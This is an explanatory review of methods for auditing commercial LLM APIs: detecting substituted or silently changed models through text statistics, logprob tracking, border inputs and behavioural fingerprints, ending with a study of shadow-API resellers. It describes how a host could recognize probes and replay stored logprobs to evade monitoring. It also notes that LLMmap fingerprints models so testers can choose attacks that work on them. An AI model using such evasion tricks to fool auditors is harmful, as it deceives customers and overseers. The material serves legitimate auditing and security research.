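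Suppose the threshold is 7 and the host sends 10% of requests to a substitute. On average, 20 of the 200 answers come from the wrong model, and the auditor needs eight high scores to flag the host. Two good models often write similar things, so many of the 20 won't stand out. If a quarter of the substitute's answers score above 3, the auditor will flag the host in about 13% of audits. That rises to 55% if 40% of the answers score above 3, and to 92% if 60% do. (These figures ignore the occasional high score among the advertised model's answers.) The actual test had a threshold of 7 for short answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and caught the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, in 33% of audits, as one would expect if about a third of the older model's answers scored above 3.

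The trial covered hosts of Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and a fixed temperature of 0.5, while long ones had up to 400 tokens and used the host's default settings. Across 26 ordinary endpoints that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 0.069. This table shows the power against each substitute when it answered 10% of 200 requests:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
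|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from a third-party host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
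| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings, and the three exceptions all involve the previous Qwen release. On long answers from the developer's own platform, the test almost never detected that release, with a power of at most 0.07 even when the old model answered a quarter of 400 requests. But when the same release came from a third-party host, the test detected it 69% of the time, even though the old model answered only 10% of 200 requests. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The two hosts' default settings may well differ, and a setting that excludes unlikely tokens would produce fewer answers that look odd.

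This weakness matters because an outdated release is one of the more plausible substitutions. A host could easily forget to upgrade some of its servers, although swapping the models deliberately wouldn't save much computing power because they are the same size. The method might do even worse if the host forgot to upgrade all its servers. The experiments don't test shares above 25%, but a complete replacement shifts the whole batch of answers, and fitting the temperature removes that sort of shift.

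The figures for power also come from artificial mixtures. The researchers combined real API answers from each substitute with answers from their own copy of the claimed model, so they haven't yet caught a dishonest host in practice. The false-alarm rates are more convincing because they come from real hosts with unknown settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took between two and eight minutes on one GPU, not counting the work of calibrating the threshold.

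Removing some of the design choices sharply reduced the test's power. Without the fitted temperature, a single threshold had to be high enough for every legitimate temperature, and power fell to zero in three of the four combinations of model and answer length. Calculating the scores from only the model's 20 most likely tokens cut power on long Qwen answers from 0.69 to 0.08, because the revealing tokens usually ranked below the top 20.

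In the same trial, MMD and the rank test had no power against a 10% substitution. TokenRhythm Technologies, which developed API-TAIL, ran the comparison and adapted both rival tests itself. It gave MMD two answers per prompt from each side instead of the usual ten, slightly altered the formula for ranks, and made both tests tolerate the same set of legitimate configurations. When it reran MMD with ten answers per prompt, the test still had no power, even with a quarter of the requests substituted. The company fixed its thresholds and comparisons before scoring any API answers, which limited its room to tune them in its own favor.

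The zeros are believable, but they mostly reflect the wide tolerance the rival tests need. Neither test corrects for a host's temperature, so a threshold that allows for every honest setting leaves little ability to detect a few substituted answers. An auditor who knows a host's exact settings doesn't need that tolerance and would get more from either test than this comparison suggests. An independent trial would still be useful.

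### Where text tests fail

In 2025, Cai and colleagues found no software method that could reliably audit any API against a provider determined to cheat, and they recommended secure hardware instead. Much of their evidence concerns text.

Researchers trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit quantized copies, using 10,000 training examples per version. Every classifier was right between 48% and 52% of the time, no better than chance. In another team's earlier work, the same approach had been about 98% accurate at identifying which of several different models wrote a text. Asking the models to identify themselves didn't help either. They usually named their family and developer, but gave reliable answers to fewer than 5% of direct questions about their size or precision, and a system prompt could make a model claim to be a different one.

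Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with greedy decoding, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. A word-for-word comparison would therefore have flagged every host.

They used Model Equality Testing to look for 8-bit copies of Llama models, and their most discouraging result was for partial substitution. For the smaller models, the test's power stayed below 0.2 even when the copy answered every request. For the larger models, power was higher when the copy answered every request, but it fell to about 0.05, the same as the false-alarm rate, when the copy answered only 20% of them.

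Later work supports part of this verdict. Zhu and colleagues used a test designed to be more sensitive and also failed to detect 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. *API-TAIL* doesn't test for 8-bit copies because it counts them as legitimate. A customer who pays for 16-bit weights and gets 8-bit ones still has little chance of finding out from the text alone.

The conclusion about partial substitution now looks too broad. Cai and colleagues mixed a model with its own 8-bit copy, which is about the hardest mixture to detect, so their 20% figure doesn't apply to a host that mixes in a different model. API-TAIL caught most such substitutes at 10%. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) also gets useful results from text, by asking models for random numbers and strings. The answers aren't truly random, and each model favors different ones, so an auditor can count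 the answers that the claimed model would rarely give. When a substitute answered 30% of requests, this test had an average power of 0.85 with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%.

That average covers only pairs of models that Zhang and colleagues had already found easy enough to tell apart. Their method also uses a much narrower definition of an honest host than API-TAIL does. When they compared hosts that claimed to serve the same model, the method flagged 14 of 15 pairs, and they attribute the differences to quantization and serving software. A developer checking whether two hosts are interchangeable could use that result, but a customer looking for fraud would have to investigate nearly every host.

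## Tests that use log probabilities or single tokens

A developer who only wants to know whether an endpoint has changed can compare today's answers with last week's, without a trusted copy of the model. The main problem is cost. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which ran benchmarks on five models four times a day and shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues developed two methods that use only the first token of each answer, which makes hourly checks of hundreds of endpoints affordable.

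### Logprob tracking

Logprob tracking works with APIs that return logprobs. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the logprobs of the most likely candidates, ignoring which token comes back. The choice of "x" is arbitrary because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter weights throughout a model, which shifts its logprobs even on a prompt unrelated to the change. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, had an AUC only about 0.01 higher than the shortest.

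Because rounding makes the logprobs vary between identical requests, the tester repeats the request in each of two periods and averages each token's logprob. If $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$, and $n$ tokens appeared in total, her measure of change is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose only two tokens appear. From the first week to the second, the first token's average logprob falls from −0.50 to −0.62, which corresponds to a drop in probability from roughly 61% to 54%. The second token's rises from −2.00 to −1.70, or from roughly 14% to 18%. The absolute differences are 0.12 and 0.30, so $S = (0.12 + 0.30)/2 = 0.21$. Without the absolute values, the fall in one token's logprob would partly cancel the rise in the other's.

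APIs return log probabilities for only the top few tokens, so a token may appear in one response and be missing from the next. The tester then assigns the missing token the lowest log probability in the response that lacks it. Its true value can't be higher than that, so this usually understates the difference between the two responses.

To test whether 0.21 is more than chance, the tester shuffles the responses between the two periods in a permutation test, as in Model Equality Testing. Three responses per period are too few. There are 20 ways to split six responses into two groups of three, and swapping the two groups leaves $S$ unchanged, so at least two of the 20 splits match the real value. The p-value therefore can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10, even if the provider has installed a completely different model. With four responses per period, the minimum is 2/70, about 0.03. Chauvin and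 colleagues used ten, which allows 184,756 splits.

### Results on altered models

Chauvin and colleagues compared logprob tracking with two older methods on TinyChange, their set of 58 altered versions of each of five models, which have between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. Some versions had between one and 512 steps of fine-tuning, with one conversation per step, and others had lost between a thousandth and all of their weights. The fine-tuning data came from real conversations with GPT-4. These resemble what the models already produce, so training on them changes the models only subtly. To reproduce the noise of a busy server, the researchers mixed their test prompts with other people's requests.

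| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The costs are for sending each method's prompts to GPT-4.1 once an hour. Logprob tracking sends one request an hour, so collecting ten responses takes ten hours. Collecting ten new responses every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

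The AUC confidence intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra exam overlap widely, so the overall AUC doesn't prove that logprob tracking is more accurate. Its advantage is clearer on small changes. It could reliably detect a model that had lost about one weight in 1,000, while the exam needed a loss of one in 16. Logprob tracking also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

All three methods had trouble with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them, which restricts the change to a few directions. In TinyChange, it also applies only to the attention layers. Chauvin and colleagues measured how far each kind of training moved the weights of the smallest model:

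| Training steps | LoRA | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000043 | 0.000013 |
| 16 | 0.000000095 | 0.00013 |
| 256 | 0.000014 | 0.0035 |

LoRA needed 256 steps to move the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers say this is because the best low-rank approximation of an update keeps only its largest components, so it is smaller than the full update. Their use of the same very low learning rate for both methods probably also contributed. Developers usually train LoRA with a higher rate, so real LoRA updates may be easier to detect than the ones tested.

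### The field study

The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million responses. An ordinary 5% false-alarm rate would have produced more than 200 false alarms a day, so they used a much stricter rule. Each hour, they calculated $S$ between two adjacent windows of 24 responses, in effect comparing one day with the next. They reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

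An $S$ of 1.0 means that the probability of a typical token has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. The shift of 0.21 in the example above would not count, and neither would many of the small changes that the method detected in TinyChange. A slow drift could also go uncounted, because the rule compares only neighbouring days.

| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of monitoring | Suspected changes |
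|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The rule flagged 37 changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, it would have flagged about six at OpenAI. It flagged none, which suggests that OpenAI's endpoints really were steadier than average. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so publishing a model's weights evidently doesn't keep a host's version of it stable. The count is high partly because the researchers spent about three-quarters of their monitoring time on hosts of open models, but these endpoints still changed roughly four times as often as those at OpenAI, xAI and Azure.

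These changes are only "suspected" because the researchers had no record of what the providers had done. In June and July 2025 they asked four companies about changes they had noticed by then. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmed cases, nobody can calculate how many of the 37 alarms were false or how many real changes the rule missed.

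Most of the alarms probably reflect real changes, since random noise would rarely produce a lasting jump of 12 standard deviations. Two of the changes showed up at both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, which makes a fluke less likely but means that the number of separate events may be 35. A real change can still be unimportant, as at one Chutes endpoint where the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers attribute this to a superficial change in the tokenizer.

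### Which APIs return logprobs

Logprob tracking is useful only where providers return logprobs, and most don't. Chauvin and colleagues tested every endpoint on OpenRouter, which gives customers access to models from more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned logprobs. Fireworks and Azure returned them for the top five tokens, xAI for the top eight, and the others for the top 20.

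Even an endpoint that returns logprobs may not allow requests this short. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, but not through OpenAI's own API. At the study's prices, generating 16 tokens an hour would raise the annual cost from $0.14 to about $1.70. More seriously, a provider can switch off logprobs altogether. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google offered them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew them from 3.0 Pro onwards, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude.

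Sources disagree about how far providers have restricted access to logprobs. The survey in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek as documenting up to 20 logprobs per token. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) states that most commercial providers now reveal only the value for the chosen token. The sources may disagree partly because a company can document an option that its newer models don't support. Access can also depend on which service handles the request. *LLMbench* (2026) reports that OpenRouter passes on logprobs for OpenAI's models but not for most open-weight models, which changed most often in the field study.

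Ellis and colleagues suggest that providers may restrict logprobs because earlier researchers used the top logprobs, together with an option to bias the choice of tokens, to work out hidden details of a model's architecture. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, argues that providers could safely return logprobs for open-weight models, where theft isn't a threat. That seems right, since anyone can already download the weights.

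Running a copy of an open model, as *API-TAIL* does, gives an auditor the copy's logprobs, not the endpoint's, so it can't replace logprob tracking.

### Border inputs

The team's second method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the model's text output. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where the two or more most likely first tokens are tied or nearly tied. Even a small change to the model can break the tie, so near-ties are useful here, although they are a nuisance in long answers.

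The effect depends on temperature. If the first of two tokens leads by a score gap of $d$, the model picks it with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

Suppose an update raises the first token's score by 0.01. The table shows how often the model then picks that token, if the two were exactly tied before the update and if they stood at 80% and 20% at $T = 1$:

| Temperature | Tied before the update | 80% and 20% before the update |
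|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% | 80.16% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | over 99.99% |

At a temperature of 1, a tester would need tens of thousands of requests to notice either change. At 0.001, the tester could detect the broken tie with a few requests. The other prompt becomes useless at low temperatures because the model picks the first token almost every time, both before and after the update.

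The paper measures this with a signal-to-noise ratio. A small shift $\delta$ in the gap changes $p$ by about $p(1-p)\delta/T$, while the standard deviation of a single random choice between the tokens is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the first by the second and squaring gives

$$\text{SNR}^2 \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}{T^2}$$

For a tie, $p(1-p)$ is 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. Without a tie, $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $T^2$, so the ratio falls to zero. The researchers prove the same result for a full vocabulary and for almost every direction of change in the weights. They call it a phase transition because there is no intermediate outcome.

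Exact ties occur mainly because computers round scores. In BF16, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two scores in that range can easily round to the same value. At a temperature of exactly zero, small variations between requests then determine which token is chosen. A host that used batch-invariant software would always return the same token, so the tester would find no border inputs at that setting, but she could compare long answers word for word instead.

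The tester finds border inputs by sending thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one first token. If a border input has two equally likely first tokens, three tries will reveal it 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two tries. The researchers calculate that a fourth try is worthwhile only if more than three-quarters of all prompts are border inputs. The tester then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to establish a reference.

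The simplest test raises an alarm if a token appears in the reference answers but not in today's, or the other way round. It almost never misses a tie that has broken completely, because 50 reference answers are virtually certain to contain both tokens. False alarms are more of a problem. With only three requests per prompt, a balanced border input produces the same token every time, and so causes a false alarm, in 25% of checks. Ten requests would reduce this to 0.2%.

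The researchers instead used five border inputs and averaged the total variation distance across them. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's earlier and current shares. If the reference is split evenly between two tokens, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5 and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. With a threshold of 0.5, an unchanged model would have to give three identical answers to each of the five inputs to trigger a false alarm, which happens by chance about once in 1,000 checks.

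B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, where hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best text-only rival reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT performed almost as well as logprob tracking, and its AUC was 0.87 even when the change was a single step of fine-tuning.

### Border inputs on commercial endpoints

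The researchers tested 1,000 prompts on each of 131 endpoints and found at least one border input on 73% of them. Doubling the number of prompts raised the share to 76%, and adding reasoning models whose first words were visible raised it to 78%. The survey included only endpoints that cost at most $0.50 per million tokens on average, so it covers few flagship models. In an earlier search that included some, the researchers found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's API but none for it on Amazon's Bedrock. B3IT can therefore monitor some models for which logprob tracking is impossible, though not at every host.

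The team monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight of them. A change counted as lasting if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Hourly checks would have cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year.

One of these changes has good independent support. According to Together AI's public changelog, on January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Together AI had announced this substitution, but customers who didn't read the changelog couldn't have known about it from the model name. The match shows that B3IT can detect a complete change of model in practice, but it doesn't confirm that the method can detect small changes.

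The researchers also suggest that changes to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud may be related to a redirect that Together AI had announced on January 23. That evidence is weaker because Together AI's changelog doesn't show what the other two hosts did.

A tester has to find border inputs separately for each model. If a prompt was a border input for one model, its odds of being one for a different model were only 1.07 times those of another prompt. For the same model at two hosts, the ratio was 2.4. After a large change, the tester must therefore repeat the search before she can detect the next change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this search by using one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every endpoint.

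The theory also doesn't fully explain how commercial APIs behave. As the researchers lowered the temperature towards zero, the number of requests they needed to find a border input approached a limit, but the number at exactly zero differed from that limit. Chauvin suspects that providers treat zero as a special case but doesn't think this fully explains the difference. A tester should at least use the same temperature for the reference and the later checks.

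### Fingerprints from one-word answers

One-word answers can also help customers check which model they are getting. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models on OpenRouter, in four languages, for things like a random number, a favourite colour or a coin flip. He usually repeated each question 30 times at a temperature of 1. Like Zhang and colleagues, he relies on each model's tendency to favour certain answers. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time he asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47.

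Bruckner compares two sets of answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. He averages it over the 40 combinations of question and language and accepts the endpoint's claimed identity if the result is below a threshold. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. Collecting all the data cost $34.44.

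The signal looks real, but the 7.3% is optimistic for an actual audit, because each same-model comparison used two halves of one set of answers, collected at the same time and from the same mix of hosts. When Bruckner compared the same model at different hosts, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. In ten of these 34 pairs, the difference was larger than the differences between the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner overstates this result when he describes the ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do, because a typical pair of different models is much further apart than this cut-off.

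A developer could use the same questions to monitor one endpoint, but Bruckner didn't measure how the answers drift over several months or how small a change they reveal. The theory of border inputs suggests the questions would be less sensitive because he asks them at a temperature of 1. The evidence so far supports using his method as a cheap check for a wrong model, while logprob tracking and B3IT are better for detecting small updates.

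### What a single token leaves out

An alarm from logprob tracking or B3IT doesn't show what has changed. New weights, another type of GPU and an edited system prompt can all shift the first token. Chauvin and colleagues argue that users should hear about any change that affects the output, whatever its cause, and they suggest using alarms to decide when to run a more expensive test. That makes sense for a developer, who can rerun her own product's tests after an alarm, but an auditor who wants to accuse a host of substitution needs other evidence.

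Some changes don't affect the first token. If a provider makes a model more likely to end its answers early, the first word may stay the same. The prompt "x" also won't trigger a filter that reacts only to dangerous requests. Many reasoning models write long hidden text before the first word the tester can see. The B3IT team had to drop two endpoints for this reason, and Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning he couldn't switch off.

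Averaging makes partial substitution hard to notice. Suppose a host sends one request in ten to another model whose logprobs differ by 2 on average. $S$ then rises by only about 0.2, far below the field study's threshold of 1.0. The other model's responses would stand out if examined individually, so it helps to keep each record as well as the averages.

A dishonest host could also recognize the test. Few ordinary customers send the letter "x" every hour and ask for one token, so a host could store the old logprobs and return them after changing the model. Chauvin and colleagues reply that this would create inconsistencies elsewhere and damage the host's reputation if anyone found out. A tester can make the test harder to recognize by varying her prompts, though this costs somewhat more. B3IT has some protection because each tester finds her own border inputs, but a host could still notice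 that she repeats them.

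## Identifying which model answered

After a change test raises an alarm, a customer who wants to know which model she is now getting has to compare the endpoint with several known models instead of with its own past behaviour. She does this with behavioural fingerprints, which are compact records of each model's answers to chosen queries.

### Why one fingerprint can't do both jobs

Suppose a tester measures how far apart two sets of answers are, and that rounding noise typically produces a distance of 1, a new system prompt 5 and a different model 20. An alarm set at about 2 would catch both kinds of change. If she instead wants to recognize a model whatever system prompt the host has added, she has to treat anything below about 10 as the same model, so she would miss a new prompt.

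Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, state the requirements for an identifying query $q$ formally. Let $M_v(q)$ be the answer of model version $v$, $s$ the set-up around it (system prompt, sampling settings and so on), and $d$ a distance between answers. A good query should satisfy both of these as far as possible:

$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[d(M_v(q),M_{v'}(q))\big] \qquad \min_q\ \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[d(s(M_v(q)),s'(M_v(q)))\big]$$

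The left-hand condition requires a query's answers to differ between versions. The right-hand condition requires them to stay the same across set-ups, so a query that meets it is almost useless for detecting a new system prompt.

Stability Monitor, the system in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, has the opposite aim. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts the first token of each answer into a list of numbers. It then compares the new answers $Y$ with a baseline $X$ using the energy distance, summed over the prompts:

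$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

The energy distance between the two sets is twice the average distance between them minus the average distances within each set. A permutation test turns it into a p-value. Because a monitor that runs all day would eventually get a low p-value by chance, the system accumulates evidence over successive checks and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold.

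In controlled trials, the method detected switches to a new model family, a new version, a different inference engine and an 8-bit copy of the model at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it flagged an endpoint hosted by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

That sensitivity would make it harder to identify a model. In November 2025, almost every check of the model Kimi-K2 at the host DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the endpoint of its developer, Moonshot, never changed. DeepInfra is unlikely to have installed new weights every few hours, and a mix of machines or software could produce the same pattern. The fingerprints are specific enough to show which host is serving a known model, but that detail would distract a customer who only wanted to know whether she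 was getting Kimi-K2.

### Asking the model for its name

The simplest identification test is to ask the endpoint what model it is. Pasquini and colleagues found that few models identified themselves correctly, and most of those gave only a family name such as Llama. Only Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 gave its exact version. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct gave the name of Google's DeepMind. The researchers attribute the misidentifications mostly to training on text written by other companies' models, usually OpenAI's.

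Suppose the genuine model gives the advertised name 95% of the time and a substitute does so 5% of the time. The genuine model is then 19 times as likely to give that name, so the name is strong evidence that the genuine model answered. But a system prompt can make the substitute use the advertised name, as Cai and colleagues found. If both models then give it equally often, the answer doesn't help identify which one is running. A wrong name doesn't prove substitution either, since an honest host of Phi-3-mini would fail the test.

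A model's answer about its own identity is more useful when the auditor compares it with the genuine model's answer to the same question, because even a false answer can help tell models apart. Phi-3-mini, for example, misidentifies itself, while Phi-3-medium correctly identifies itself as Phi. Pasquini and colleagues got the most consistent replies by asking who created the model, because system prompts affect that answer less than the name the model gives.

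### How LLMmap builds and matches a fingerprint

LLMmap is named after Nmap, a program that security testers use to identify the operating system of a remote computer. It is meant to let testers identify the model inside an application and then choose attacks that work on it. An auditor can also use it to check a seller's claim about which model it provides.

The researchers started with about 50 questions and used a search program to pick eight that worked well together. The candidates included questions about the model's origin and training, harmful requests that provoke a characteristic refusal, ethical questions, and sentences that mix languages. A ready-made language tool converts each question and each answer into 1,024 numbers. A small neural network then combines the eight question-and-answer pairs into one fingerprint of 384 numbers, and a final layer matches the fingerprint to one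 of 42 model versions.

The researchers simulated 75 applications for each model, with different temperatures and system prompts, to train the network to recognize a model regardless of its set-up. Some applications also inserted retrieved documents or asked for step-by-step reasoning. On prompts and settings that were not in its training data, the network identified the correct version 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% of the time with three.

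LLMmap's lowest accuracy was about 85%, for Meta's Llama 3 70B, which it often confused with Smaug, a fine-tuned version of the same model. This is a serious weakness for an auditor, because a host could plausibly update a model to a fine-tuned copy without announcing it. A host can also interfere with the test. Replacing the answers to two types of question cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, although switching to other types of question largely restored it.

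### When the true model is not on the list

The 95.3% figure applies only when the true model is one of the 42. The classifier can only choose from that list, so it will misidentify a newly released model as an older one.

The researchers also built an open-set version, which compares the 384 numbers with a database of stored fingerprints. An auditor can add a new model to the database without retraining the network. This version was right 91% of the time for models it had trained on and 81% for models it knew only from the database. If the database has no entry for the true model, a further classifier has to decide whether the nearest match is close enough to accept. This classifier was right a little over 82% of the time.

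An unlisted model's nearest match may not even be the model it was derived from. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) ran LLMmap on 22 models derived from others and ranked the possible parents of each. The true parent ranked first in five cases and among the top three in 11.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) builds fingerprints from moderately obscure facts. Most models know common facts, so questions about them don't distinguish one model from another. If a fact is too obscure, even the same model gives a different answer each time. A model answers some questions between these extremes consistently, sometimes with the same wrong number, while other models answer differently. In a comparison of four models, each repeated its own answers to these questions 84% to 93% of the time, and the others agreed with it 44% to 79% of the time.

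The auditor asks the genuine model to propose obscure numerical facts. She then asks it about each fact again under different prompts and settings, and keeps the questions that always get the same answer. She asks these once more to measure how often the model disagrees with itself. Suppose it does so on 4 of 200 questions. The true rate could be higher than 2%, so KBF uses a 99% upper confidence limit, which is 5.7% here. The auditor flags an endpoint if a model with that rate would produce at least as many mismatches less than 5% of the time, which here means 18 or more out of 200. A substitute that agreed on 70% of the questions would produce about 60 mismatches.

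KBF detected all 155 substitutions that Fang and colleagues tried among 16 commercial endpoints, counting only substitutes that were cheaper or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models, or in 28 more checks with a larger set of models. No false alarms in 44 checks is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. For partial substitution, KBF asks the questions twice, and it detects 95% of cases only when the substitute answers at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models.

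The researchers also tried rival methods on five models, each in six set-ups with different role prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents:

| Method | False alarms on the right model | Substitutions caught |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| IRIS | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
| LLMmap | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| Model Equality Testing | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

KBF had an advantage in this trial because it discards any question whose answer changes with the set-up. The set-ups did affect the answers, so Model Equality Testing's 29 alarms are mistakes only for an auditor who wants to identify the model. LLMmap's result is more clearly a failure, because it was trained to ignore such differences. This may be partly because its network learned from models from 2024 and earlier, while most of the models in this trial were much newer.

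### Random sequences and the size of an audit

Like Bruckner's one-word questions, *FLIPS* (2026) relies on patterns in what models produce when asked for random output. It asks for a random sequence of two given symbols, scores the sequence with standard tests of randomness, and uses a classifier to match the scores to an "instance" (a model in a particular set-up). It correctly identified about 76% of 32-token samples. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) reports that FLIPS's accuracy is below 70% for a single query with 237 possible instances. Guessing would be right 0.4% of the time, so the signal is strong, but one answer is not enough to justify an accusation.

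IRIS, a test by Zhang and colleagues based on requests for random numbers and strings, identifies models about as accurately as FLIPS. Given a single answer from one of six models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, IRIS identified the right model 92.7% of the time and FLIPS 92.1%. IRIS can also estimate what share of requests a substitute answers and how many requests an audit needs.

The auditor first collects answers from the genuine model and from a library of likely substitutes. She trains a classifier on them and sets a threshold beyond which an answer counts as a "tell", one that the genuine model would rarely give. Let $a$ be the share of tells from the genuine model, $q$ the share from the substitute and $f$ the share from the suspect endpoint. The estimated share of substituted requests is

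$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{f-a}{q-a}$$

If 2% of the genuine model's answers are tells, 62% of the substitute's are, and 16 of 80 answers from the endpoint are, then the estimated share of answers from the substitute is (0.20 − 0.02)/(0.62 − 0.02) = 30%. If the substitute isn't in the library, the auditor doesn't know its tell rate, $q$, but she can set it to its maximum of 1 to get a lower bound of 18%.

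She decides how many requests to send before she contacts the suspect endpoint, so she can't simply keep going until she gets an alarm. In the easiest case, the genuine model almost never gives a tell and a single one is enough to raise an alarm. To keep the chance of missing a substitute below $\delta$, she then needs

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\rho\,q}$$

requests. With $q = 0.6$ and a 5% chance of a miss, detecting a 10% share takes 50 requests and a 5% share takes 100. To keep false alarms below 5% in 50 requests, the genuine model must give a tell at most once in about 1,000 answers. If the two models' answers overlap more than that, the number of requests grows with $1/\rho^2$, and halving the share quadruples the cost.

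With 17 models from OpenRouter, the median pair needed about 64 requests to detect a substitute with a 5% share and 8 to detect one with a 40% share. The full audit is stricter about false alarms and needs more requests. It took 80 to reach a power of 0.85 against a 30% share. Removing the substitute from the library reduced the power only to 0.78. These averages exclude 54 of the 272 pairs, often pairs of closely related models, which *API-TAIL* also had trouble with.

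### The audit of shadow APIs

Identification matters most when a customer buys from a reseller she knows little about. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to commercial models, often to people in countries where the developers don't sell it. The study counted a service as a shadow API only if it used its own credentials with the developer and didn't document where it sent requests, which excluded OpenRouter and Azure.

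The researchers looked for these services in the code behind academic papers. Among papers accepted at two major conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects that called language models through an API, 21 of which used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, added any new services they found, and repeated the search until they found no more. In total, they identified 17 services used in 187 papers. Individuals who didn't disclose their identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

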